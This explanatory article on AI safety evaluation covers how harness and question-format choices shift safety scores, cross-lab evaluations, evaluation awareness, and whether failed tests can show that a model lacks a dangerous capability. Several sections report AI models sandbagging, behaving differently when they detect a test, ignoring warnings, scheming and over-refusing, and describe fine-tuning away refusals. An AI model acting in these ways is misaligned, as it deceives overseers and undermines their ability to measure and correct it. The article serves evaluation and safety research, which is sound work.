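Test settings affect how safely a model behaves as well as how much it can do, but the direction of their effect on safety is harder to predict. A larger budget or a better harness usually raises a capability score, so testers can tell in advance which of two setups is likely to produce the higher score. They can't do this for propensity tests, which measure how a model tends to behave, because the same change could make its behavior more or less safe. More time to reason may help a model recognize a harmful request, or may lead it to produce a justification for complying. Tools let a model check doubtful facts but also give it more ways to do damage.

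Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, a set of recommendations published on 13 November 2026, reduces a safety test to one question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" The post explains that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

One genuine success shows that a model has an ability, whatever the setup. But most decisions about a model's conduct depend on how often it misbehaves in the setup people will use. Suppose a coding assistant deletes files without permission in 2% of runs with reasoning switched off and in 6% with it on. Each rate applies only to a product that ships with the same setting. The developer could use the higher rate to be cautious, but would have to run both tests to learn which setting produces it, and the next model might reverse the order.

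### Six models, four configurations

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, asked whether safety scores from a bare model still hold when the model runs inside a harness. The six models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each faced 2,617 items from four benchmarks:

- BBQ (800 items) tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers questions about people.
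- TruthfulQA (817 items) offers popular misconceptions among its wrong answers.
- A sycophancy set (500 items) tests whether a model sides with a user who has strong opinions.
- A mix of XSTest and OR-Bench (500 items) tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound harmful.

Every model answered every item in four configurations. In the direct configuration, the model received the question and replied. In the ReAct configuration, it could reason and use a calculator, a text search or a scratchpad for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent configuration, another copy of the model criticised the first answer, which the model could then revise once. In the map-reduce configuration, the model split the question into parts, separate calls answered the parts, and a final call combined the results. This produced 62,808 responses. Gringras discarded 2,696,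 mostly because a provider had served the wrong Gemini model, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

The models responded safely 75.9% of the time when called directly. ReAct and the critic each lowered that figure by 0.8 percentage points, and Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 2 points as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe response for every 14 responses.

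These averages combine large changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce cut Opus 4.6's rate of resisting the user's opinion from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over the five models with usable data rose by 0.4 points, so a tester who looked only at the average would have concluded that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy.

Gringras found a possible reason in how models split the questions. The models often copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the parts. Opus did this on about half the items, and it resisted the user on 18.7% of those, compared with 46.0% of the rest. Llama did so on only about a quarter of the items. Models may be copying these details on items where they would have given way anyway, so this explanation still needs testing.

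Even a step meant to make answers safer can lower the score. Some BBQ passages state the answer, while others don't give enough information, so the correct reply is that the answer can't be determined. The critic, which was instructed to look for bias among other faults, raised accuracy on the questions without a stated answer from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on those with one.

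In a follow-up, Gringras compared chains of four calls that differed only in how forcefully they told the model to look for a particular fault. Compared with direct calls, forceful instructions to look for bias made all six models 2.3 to 22 points worse on BBQ, while forceful instructions to look for misconceptions made all six 0.4 to 18.7 points better on TruthfulQA. Mild instructions changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points, so the extra calls alone did not cause the losses.

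### How much of the drop comes from the question format

Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question up. The separate calls then treated the question as open-ended, and the final call had to match their answers to the options. To measure how much this mattered, Gringras included the options in every call, with an instruction to consider them, and tested five models this way on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

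| Model | Safe answers, direct | Safe answers, map-reduce | Safe answers, options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103, or about 60%. This is only a rough estimate of the share due to format, because BBQ and TruthfulQA are the benchmarks where map-reduce lowered scores the most, and the note about the options may itself have helped. Longer reasoning does not seem to have caused the loss. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length with the options in view, the changes in their scores on another set of 200 questions ranged from −0.4 to +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered their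 scores on the same questions by 5.5 to 30 points.

Question format also matters without a harness. Gringras asked five models 220 questions, including some from the general-knowledge test MMLU, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| MMLU (capability) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

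Switching all tests from multiple choice to open-ended questions would raise a model's safety scores and lower its knowledge scores without any change to the model. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. The switch can also change which model scores best. GPT-5.2 led on sycophancy in multiple-choice form, with 57.1% to Opus 4.6's 42.1%, but Opus led in open-ended form, with 75.0% to 60.0%.

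According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic similarly warned in its November post that results can change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and even on how the answer options are arranged.

### Can one score rank models by safety?

The models' ranking also changed from one benchmark to another. When called directly, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion 42.5% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Llama 4. But GPT-5.2 also refused 57.1% of the harmless requests in the refusal benchmark. The published totals imply that it handled roughly 56% of that benchmark correctly and Llama 4 about 82%. Which model is safer depends on whether one is more concerned about flattery or needless refusal.

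Gringras used a reliability coefficient to estimate how well the average over the four benchmarks shows how models compare. The coefficient runs from 0 (almost useless) to 1 (dependable). The estimate was 0.251, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.879, nearly the whole scale. With six models and four benchmarks, the study can't establish that safety rankings are unreliable in general, but it does show that nobody has good grounds for basing a release decision on this average.

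Gringras also calculated that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the harness only 0.5%. This comparison understates how much the harness can matter for a particular model. The benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, which inflates their share, and shifts like those of Opus and Llama cancel out when the harness's share is calculated.

The study has limits that bear on safety decisions. It covers fairly ordinary faults, and Gringras did not test whether format matters as much for scheming or dangerous knowledge. Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also helped build the test software. Excluding Opus reduces the loss from map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6.

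### Judging an action and taking it

Many safety tests ask a model whether an action is acceptable, while a deployed agent has to decide what to do next. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured whether the same fact influences the judgment and the decision equally. They wrote 300 pairs of situations in which an agent is about to take an action, such as uploading a file. The situations in each pair differ only in one fact, which determines whether the action is safe. For example, company policy permits the upload in one version and forbids it in the other.

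The researchers put each situation to six models in three ways. They asked for a verdict (allow or block), they asked the model to confirm the action or stop, or they let the model continue with any action it liked. For verdicts, they defined the model's sensitivity to the fact as

*P*(block | unsafe) − *P*(block | safe)

and for the other two forms as

*P*(takes the action | safe) − *P*(takes the action | unsafe)

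A model that always responds correctly scores 100 points, and one that ignores the fact scores 0.

| Model | Giving a verdict | Confirming or stopping | Choosing freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

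When asked for a verdict, GLM blocked 59.4% of the unsafe actions and 0.6% of the safe ones. When it could choose freely, it took the safe actions every time and the unsafe ones 98.3% of the time. It ranks third of the six models on verdicts and last on free choice. The models also differ in how much their sensitivity to an explicit rule falls between verdict and free choice. Mistral's fell from 86.7 points to 78.7, while DeepSeek's fell from 88.3 to 5.8.

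A model asked to confirm an action faces an explicit checkpoint and has fewer options than a model choosing freely. Chen and colleagues varied these two factors separately. Presenting the decision as a checkpoint raised sensitivity in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points, while the effect of limiting the options varied in size and direction. The checkpoint is therefore one of the few settings whose effect has a consistent direction, at least in these models, which included no Claude or GPT model. A test that pauses an agent and asks it to decide will probably make it look more careful than it is when nothing prompts it to pause.

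Chen and colleagues recorded only the model's first response, before any tool ran, so they could not tell whether an agent would have corrected itself a step later. Their pairs are also imperfect, since two people independently checked 120 of them and both approved 105 on every criterion.

### Two developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on the same day in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 using its own tools with "minimal adjustments", and compared them with four of its own models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half, which also used Anthropic's own tools with minimal changes.

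Keeping the tools unchanged saved work, but it meant the models were tested under unequal conditions. Anthropic could not test o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools did not suit the interface that o3-pro required. In its automated auditing tests, Anthropic ran the Claude models without extended reasoning but compared them with o3 and o4-mini, which are reasoning models. OpenAI usually turned on Claude's reasoning, so the two reports describe the same Claude models under different settings.

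OpenAI's results don't show that Anthropic's choice consistently put Claude at a disadvantage. Reasoning models tended to do best across the exercise, but Claude did better with reasoning off in one jailbreak test. Opus 4 also did better with reasoning off in tests for scheming, which ran 13 simulated situations 100 times each. Reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest scheming rates in those tests.

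The source of the prompts also matters. In one set of tests, users try to get a model to break its operator's instructions. People probing particular OpenAI models had written those conversations, and OpenAI replayed them word for word to the other models. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did slightly better than o3, which OpenAI expected because the prompts targeted its own models' weaknesses. Nobody had searched for Claude's weaknesses in a similar way, so the comparison may favor Claude. The scheming tests also began as attempts to catch scheming in OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, but the two companies' models scored almost the same on them.

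Making test conditions more equal can make a model look weaker than it would be in a product that uses features the test left out. OpenAI's interface has a separate channel for a developer's instructions, but Claude's doesn't, so OpenAI left the channel out of the comparison. On a test in which a maths tutor must not give away the answer, restoring the channel raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

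Some of the differences came from the scoring. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on one jailbreak benchmark. After reading many of the failures, OpenAI concluded that mistakes by the automated grader caused most of the gap. The grader tended to mark tactful refusals as failures, and it erred more often on Claude's responses.

Both companies warned against exact comparisons. Bowman and colleagues call the absolute values of their auditing scores "not meaningful", because the scores depend heavily on 250 starting prompts that they describe as fairly arbitrary. They do think that clear differences between models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 being more willing to help with harmful requests, generally reflect real differences in behaviour. A difference that large would probably remain if the test conditions were equal, but a gap of a few points might not, even if it was statistically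 significant.

### Refusal rates and longer conversations

A change in refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the requests were harmful. In Gringras's study, map-reduce cut GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless requests from 57.1% to 37.1%, which is an improvement. It also cut Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests from 94.4% to 83.2%, which is a deterioration.

According to Ryan, Anthropic's post uses conversations about suicide and self-harm as an example. A model that refused all of them would score perfectly on a refusal test but fail to support the person or direct them to human help. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

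Refusals can also be hard to detect. Gringras compared a language-model judge with a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. Using the program would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings about harnesses.

Anthropic also recommends tests that run over several turns, because people often extract harmful information gradually and a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. For example, a test with one prompt would have missed a problem found in Anthropic's exchange with OpenAI. When simulated users described what seemed to be delusions, the models generally pushed back at first and suggested getting help, but a few turns later they began encouraging those beliefs.

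How safely a model behaves also depends on the product it runs in. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers applying for its grants, advises against testing through a developer interface if the risk concerns a consumer chatbot. Both companies used developer interfaces in their exchange and relaxed some of the external filters, so Bowman and colleagues say that many of their findings will not carry over to ChatGPT.

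### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can affect results even when testers have chosen every setting well. It could lead a model to sandbag on a capability test or to behave better than usual on a propensity test. In the 2025 system card reporting its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that the model recognised many of the test environments and would then "generally behave unusually well" (quoted in Tangermann, *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*).

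Later results suggest, by contrast, that a model may behave worse in a test than in real use if it believes nothing is at stake. Anthropic recreated a set of cybersecurity incidents in simulation and ran two newer models through them. These models took harmful actions less often than Claude Mythos 5 had, but still at rates that concerned the company. In every case, they had first stated that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

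In December 2026, OpenAI reported a similar pattern in models that do a lot of "metagaming", its term for reasoning that goes beyond the task itself to how someone will grade or oversee it. These models heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. For instance, a model that thinks it is being tested for persistence might treat a warning as another obstacle to get around.

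The test scores were still useful for comparing models, because models that did better in the test also tended to do better in production. Suppose three models heed 60%, 70% and 80% of warnings in a test, and 85%, 90% and 95% in production. The test ranks the models correctly but greatly overstates how often each one ignores a warning. The ranking is less reliable when one model metagames much more than another, because the gap between test and production may then differ between the two.

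One remedy is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that models suspect a test about as often in these simulations as in production, which is not true of traditional tests. The method also predicted rates of misbehaviour in production. It works less well when a model uses tools, because another model has to invent the tools' replies and inconsistencies can reveal the simulation. It may also miss failures too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary conversations. OpenAI therefore also has AI agents search for misbehaviour by repeatedly altering tasks. This can uncover rare failures but does not measure how often they occur in ordinary use.

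OpenAI notes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. A developer can therefore rerun an old propensity test on a newer model with the same settings and get a different score, partly because the newer model recognizes the test as artificial.

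## How can testing support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

A developer that wants to release a model without extra protections often argues that the model poses no unacceptable risk because it could not do serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an "inability argument". The main evidence is usually a test that the model failed. But models fail tests for many reasons, and several common ones, such as a refusal or a poorly designed test harness, would not stop an attacker for long. The developer therefore has to explain why nobody else would get the model to succeed.

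### From a failed test to "the model cannot do this"

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the whole argument as it applies to hacking. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. The template starts from the conclusion that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to the test results.

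The developer first lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a type of harm and a target. In one example, a person with no technical expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer then chooses proxy tasks for those skills, such as capture-the-flag challenges, and decides whether the model will attempt them alone or with a person's help. If the results stay below the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that the model does not enable that attack.

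It is easier to see what the argument takes for granted by reading it upwards from the failed test.

| Step | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed the tasks, so it would also fail them in an attacker's hands | The testers drew out at least as much ability as the attacker could | The attacker has a better harness, more attempts or a fine-tuned copy |
| It would fail the tasks, so it lacks the skill | The tasks are good stand-ins for the skill | Real targets allow an approach that the test ruled out |
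| It lacks the skill, so it cannot make this attacker much more effective | The tests capture what a person and the model can do together | The person supplies the piece that the model is missing |
| It does not enable the listed attacks, so it enables no serious attack | The list includes the easiest ways to cause serious harm | Someone finds an easier way |
| It is safe today, so it is safe to release | The developer can retest and respond as attackers' methods improve | A new harness appears after the developer has published the weights |

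Goemans and colleagues call the possible failures "defeaters" and want developers to write them into the case. They also keep the list of attacks short by choosing those that demand the least skill, since a model that can't help with an easy attack is unlikely to help with a hard one. That rule is sensible for people, but the same tasks aren't always easy for AI models. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give the example of a language model also trained on genomes, which might identify biological threats that humans miss. For new kinds of cyberattack, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a promise to revise the safety case, so testing supports only part of the claim even in their template.

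Researchers differ on what to do about weak assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (2024), an earlier paper by Barnett and Thiergart, argues that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, and that regulators should halt development when developers can't do so. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some claims in their template could be false, but think an explicit argument is still better than an implicit one because critics can see where they disagree.

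Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can establish an upper bound on everything a model could do, but they allow that tests might show that a model lacks abilities an attacker could misuse. Testers who are better than any likely attacker at drawing out a model's abilities could, in principle, find whatever the attacker would find. This reasoning does not extend to a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had discovered.

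### What 100 failures prove

Even an ideal setup leaves some uncertainty, because a model that succeeds only rarely may fail every time in a short test. Suppose a model makes 100 independent attempts at a task and fails all of them. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a model fails all *n* attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is about 3% for 100 attempts.

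At a success rate of 3% per attempt, an attacker with 10 attempts succeeds at least once about 26% of the time, and one with 100 attempts about 95% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). The second figure comes from the same equation as the limit, so a test with no successes can never exclude near-certain success for an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did. To show that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the testers would need to lower the limit on *p* to about 0.05%, which takes roughly 5,800 failures in a row. These success probabilities are worst cases consistent with the data, and the true rate may well be zero.

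If the testers instead try 100 different targets once each, the 3% is a limit on the average success rate across targets. The model might always break into 3 targets in every 100 and never into the others. In that case, retrying would not help an attacker who wanted to get into one particular company, but an attacker who would accept any victim could work through 100 targets and expect about three successes.

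None of this corrects for weak elicitation, because *p* is the success rate *under the testers' setup*. If a bug in the harness cuts off the end of the instructions, the model never receives the description of what it is supposed to find. After 100 failures the limit on *p* is 3%, and after 10,000 it is 0.03%. Yet the model might succeed 40% of the time once the bug is fixed. The extra runs only make the estimate of the model's performance with the broken harness more precise.

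An early result on CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark from Meta, greatly understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do. Barnett and Thiergart report that the model at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new harness, and it exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Repeating the original test many times would have confirmed the 5% score without revealing that the model could do better with a different harness.

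### Ruling out the uninteresting reasons for failure

METR's 2024 guidelines were an early attempt to specify how much repair work testers should do before they count a failure against a model. They sort failures into three groups:

- *Spurious failures* are easy to fix and have little to do with ability. The model refuses, for instance, or submits an answer without checking it although most of its budget remains.
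- *Real failures* have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that works here but would cause trouble elsewhere. A model may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, yet do worse on other tasks if told to hurry.

Testers first try to fix all three on a set of practice tasks, and then run the real test on different tasks. If a spurious failure turns up in the real test, testers must rerun the task, patch the problem and continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures count as failures, provided that the testers made an honest effort to fix that type of failure on the practice tasks. Counting a refusal as a success makes sense for an inability claim, where the dangerous mistake is a score that is too low, though it would be absurd in a product comparison.

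METR also wanted testers to state that they knew of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and suggested that a second team check this by trying to get a higher score. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

By July 2025, AISI's teams were using a shared checklist. It covers experimental design (a baseline, a pilot study, precautions against leaked test data) and elicitation, such as fixing egregious failures and trying every prompting technique that might help. Researchers also record what didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat it. These negative results are a large part of the evidence for a claim that a model lacks a capability, because a low score is much stronger evidence after ten documented attempts to raise it than if nobody has tried.

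### Matching the attacker

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to match their elicitation to both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Testers might need only ordinary tools and a modest budget to represent a lone amateur. A criminal group could afford long runs and a custom harness, and a state agency could also fine-tune the model by training it further on tasks like the one it wants done.

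Barnett and Thiergart think that testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, whose abilities are classified and so hard to match deliberately. Testers at a developer have some advantages over outsiders, including access to models without safety training and the ability to fine-tune. But an attacker who steals the weights gets many of the same advantages, so a claim of inability that relies on these advantages also depends on the developer keeping the weights secure.

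Testing a helpful-only model removes the most obvious obstacle, refusals. Redwood Research points out that the training behind such a model mainly removes habits that appear across many tasks, such as a general aversion to anything harmful. It may not remove a habit that appears only on the task that matters. Fine-tuning on that type of task works better, as long as the training tasks resemble the test closely enough for the habit to appear in both.

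Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. That is acceptable if the attacker could do the same training, as anyone can with published weights. If the attacker has only a chat window, the fine-tuned score will probably overstate the risk.

### Leaving a safety margin

Testers will always miss something, so a careful developer stops claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability once its score comes within some margin of the level of real concern. In the earlier example, concern began at 50 solved tasks and the alert was set at 35, leaving a margin of 15. The EU's code requires such margins, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin adds that their size must take account of gaps in earlier evaluations.

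Nobody has a reliable way to choose the size of the margin. Fifteen points would cover the average gains from larger token budgets that McFadyen and colleagues measured, but would fall far short of the jump from 5% to 71% on CyberSecEval 2. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing for several attempts, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. A margin can make up for small shortfalls in elicitation, preferably ones that testers have measured on similar tasks, but not for a setup that understates a score by a factor of five.

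A margin also has to be measured from a fixed level. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of 12 companies, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Policies often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, which lets a developer claim any margin it likes.

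### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They did this because attackers can train away refusals, so testing how often the released version refuses would have revealed little about misuse.

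OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, could collect specialised data and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's best methods for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces behaviour that earns a reward.

The first round of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, with no loss of general ability. For biology, the researchers then trained the model to use a web browser while working on specialist questions, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and blocked websites that contained the solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

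The study mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. For biology, it used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent what an attacker could get by defeating o3's safeguards. It also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to measure how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what was already available.

| Test | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
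|---|---|
| Four main biology tests | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the other three |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below the expert baseline, despite targeted training |
| Four outside biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | Similar to o3 on average; about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Slightly above the original gpt-oss, within the margin of error; below o3 |
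| Five simulated networks | 0% without hints, as for every model tested |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer any of them, while the fine-tuned version scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%.

Neither change helped with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing provided useful information only 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues tried several other techniques, including training on a stronger model's successful runs, but none added more than four points. The remaining failures were mostly general, such as misjudging how long a command would take or abandoning a promising approach. In METR's terms, some of these look more like spurious failures or tradeoffs than real failures, so a better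 harness might have fixed them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their harness was simple.

They also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set through repeated attempts alone. An attacker searching open-source code in private could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

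OpenAI argues that gpt-oss stays below o3 even after worst-case training, and that o3 is itself below "High", the level at which OpenAI's policy says a model could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The study supports the first claim well. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the comparison models, so the conditions mostly favoured gpt-oss, yet it still usually did worse than o3. The same imbalance exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over the other open-weight models, which is the safer error when arguing that the release adds little risk.

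The second part is harder to assess. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods before the release, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High, and OpenAI described a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them. OpenAI reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented and its request for criteria only partly addressed. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review the published account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an earlier draft, but it did not change its conclusions.

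Comparisons with existing models also become outdated quickly. AISI found in 2026 that two newer open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could add up to a high level of danger. If that happens, developers can't take back the weights they have already published.

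### When the model may be sandbagging

A model that deliberately underperforms could defeat most of these precautions. A larger budget doesn't help if the model uses it to produce wrong answers. To study the problem, researchers usually build "password-locked" models, which they train to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. The password lets them confirm that the model still has the ability.

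In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest between two teams drawn from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two password-locked and three benign. It also gave the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the other team. The second team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

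In the first phase, the second team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three benign models of sandbagging and missed one of the sandbaggers. In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models, but it still judged only two correctly.

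Training worked much better than detection. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training on other tasks or training the models not to refuse did not, so testing a helpful-only version would not have been an adequate check.

Detection failed partly because training sometimes improved the benign models too, which made them look as if they had been hiding an ability. This matters less for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because the developer can use the score after training whether the model had been hiding the ability or had only needed an example.

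Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags to pursue its own goals. Both of their sandbagging models came from the same base model, and their tests had clear right answers.

Researchers have since found a way to get a similar result without retraining. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared the internal activity of locked models when they answered honestly and when they underperformed. They then edited the activity during a test so that it matched the honest state along the direction where the two differed. If *h* is the list of numbers that describes the activity at one layer, *v* is that direction (with length 1) and *t* is the honest value, the edit is

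*h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *tv*

The middle term removes the model's existing value along *v*, and the last term adds the honest value. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between honest and sandbagged scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. It failed on models with a different type of protection that continually disrupts their internal activity, and a direction found for one method of inducing sandbagging did not work for another. The technique also needs a few matched examples of honest and underperforming answers, which would be hard to collect from a model that testers only suspect of sandbagging.

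Reinforcement learning, the main method in OpenAI's study, can only reward good answers that the model produces. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that some deliberately locked models resisted reinforcement learning, even though training on correct examples quickly restored their abilities. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can write a demonstration of an attack that no human has thought of, so training on correct examples, the most dependable check on sandbagging, works best for skills that people already have.

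Probes may improve, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that they still carry over poorly from one kind of deception to another. In the meantime, developers can at least test their own elicitation procedure by running it on a password-locked model, as METR suggested in its 2024 guidelines, to see whether it finds an ability known to be there.

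### Do companies justify their claims?

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post from June 2025, criticizes developers for publishing test scores and stating a conclusion without explaining how the scores support it. OpenAI said that its models had not succeeded sufficiently at professional hacking challenges, although its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and it did not say what score would have been enough. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge about biological, chemical and other weapons, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly observed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but it thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so Sonnet 4 could be less capable and still be dangerous.

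A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability can be true even when the evidence for it is weak. The post accepts that the model in Meta's hacking tests did not have dangerous abilities, even though those tests could not have shown this.

The Future of Life Institute compared the elicitation that eight developers reported for their models as of November 2025. For its weapons tests, Anthropic reported using helpful-only models, tools, and prompts revised after studying failures. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts per challenge in its hacking tests. OpenAI mentioned custom training and harnesses without specifying which tests used them. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud reported no elicitation. These five may have done some privately, but outsiders have no reason to rely on a low score from any of them.

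OpenAI's appeal to holistic judgment has some merit, because no single score separates a safe model from a dangerous one, and a rigid cutoff on a flawed test could be worse than expert opinion. But when thresholds are private, outsiders can't check whether the company moved them after it saw the results.

Developers have also responded by claiming less often that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, and Anthropic said that it could not rule out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4 the way it had for Sonnet 4. A developer that concedes a model may be dangerous has to base its case for release on safeguards.

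### When worst-case assumptions pile up

Testers can also be too cautious. Each worst-case assumption may be reasonable alone, but together they can describe a very rare attacker. Suppose a developer sets the attacker's budget, skill and patience each at a level that only 5% of attackers exceed. If the three are independent, only one in 8,000 attackers exceeds all three levels (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05).

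That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem. Money, skill and patience tend to go together, since a well-funded group can hire experts and wait. If they always went together, one attacker in 20 would exceed all three levels. An attacker can also make up for having less of one by having more of another. If the danger were the sum of three independent inputs that each followed the same bell curve, about one attacker in 460 would exceed the developer's worst case. To get a total that 5% of attackers exceed, the developer would set each input at about its 83rd percentile instead of its 95th.

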